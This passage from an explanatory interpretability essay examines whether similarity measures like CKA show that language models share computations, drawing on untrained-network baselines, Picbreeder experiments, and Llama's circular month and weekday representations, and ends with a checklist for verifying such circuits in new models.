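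Usama and Chang then tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They conclude that the shared information has little effect on the answers. But information that predicts whether an answer will be right may not help produce that answer, so removing it might change very little even in two models that reason identically.

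They expect findings about how models process input to transfer between models, but not findings about later reasoning. CKA is a poor guide to whether either kind will transfer. Two layers with low CKA can still be related by a linear map, which is enough to carry vectors between them. High CKA doesn't establish that the next layers perform the same calculation.

### What the untrained networks show

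Different models with random weights can produce similar geometries because they receive the same prompts. Suppose an untrained model represents a prompt as the average of random token vectors. "Red cat" and "red dog" share a token, so their averages have a clearly positive inner product, while "red cat" and "blue fish" have an inner product near zero. Almost any set of high-dimensional random vectors gives this result. A real untrained transformer is more complicated, but its hidden states probably also reflect shared words and prompt length.

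The trained models' CKA before the decision is 0.875, barely above the untrained models' 0.864, so a high CKA between trained models is not by itself evidence of shared learning.

Usama and Chang also argue that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. CKA scores alone can't establish this, because they don't show which relations produced them. For example, an untrained model gives each month a random vector, which leaves all twelve about equally far apart. With 1,000 coordinates, two such models would have a CKA of about 0.99 on the months, although neither arranges them in a circle. In the worked example, the models with four and two dimensions both arrange the months in a circle in calendar order, but their CKA is only 0.97. Learning a circle can therefore lower two models' CKA even though it gives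 them a meaningful structure in common.

The result also depends on which layers are compared, since the trained models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.944, above the untrained average. The overall decline is not specific to CKA, because nearest-neighbour overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. But the similarity between trained models could still reflect the meaning of the prompts, while the similarity between untrained models reflects only their wording. Researchers could test this by removing the part of each Gram matrix that shared words and prompt length predict before comparing models.

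### Equal outputs, different internals

Two models with matching outputs don't necessarily share a circuit either. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that each draw one image by turning a pixel's coordinates into its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images by choosing which ones to develop further. The team trained the others by gradient descent to produce the same images.

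Because the input is a position in the image, the researchers could display every neuron's response as a picture. A bred network and a trained network that drew the same skull had very different internal organisation. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured, because they split one concept across separate parts, and entangled, because changing one feature also changed unrelated ones. Adjusting a weight in the bred networks could vary a feature of the image with much less effect on the others.

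Kumar and colleagues' result proves that identical behaviour can have very different internal causes. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they compared two very different ways of finding a network, while makers of language models all use gradient descent. They discuss large models only by analogy. They also suggest that the ability to add numbers may be fractured, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses one set of neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

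### Where models do use the circle

None of these results refutes the word-statistics explanation, which predicts only where words lie in relation to one another, not how a model later calculates with them. The results also don't show that geometry is irrelevant to computation, because Llama adds with number circles of the same kind as those in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, even when the question is about months.

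Llama also appears to use the circle of weekdays when it produces an answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a closed curve through Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 hidden states for the seven possible answers. As they moved a hidden state along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve correlated with differences between the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

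This is causal evidence that positions on the circle affect the output. But layer 28 comes well after the addition in layer 18, so this evidence does not conflict with the findings of Feucht and colleagues. Several of them also worked on this study.

The weekday circle's effect on a model's answer depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved its representation of the weekday along the circle towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour hardly changed. An equally large push away from the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

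### Checks for each new model

To apply Feucht and colleagues' explanation to another model, researchers would need to check several things in that model:

- Location. The relevant shape has to be present at the token and layer where the calculation happens. In Llama, the circle of months is present at the month's own token, but not at the last token when the model adds.
- Readability. Later layers must be able to extract what the circuit needs. The LSTM whose number embeddings had strong Fourier peaks but no readable remainders would fail this check.
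- Causal effect. Inserting the representation of 14 from "6+8=" into a month question should produce "February". Random changes of the same size should not.
- Errors. A model that adds first and converts afterwards should be less reliable when the total passes December. If it rotates around the circle, passing December should make no difference.
- Components. Neuron numbers do not correspond between separately trained models, so researchers have to find the neurons that do the adding again and switch them off to confirm their role.

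The error check needs only the model's answers, so it is an easy place to start. It can't settle the question alone, since a model might have trouble with questions that go past December simply because they are rarer in its training text.
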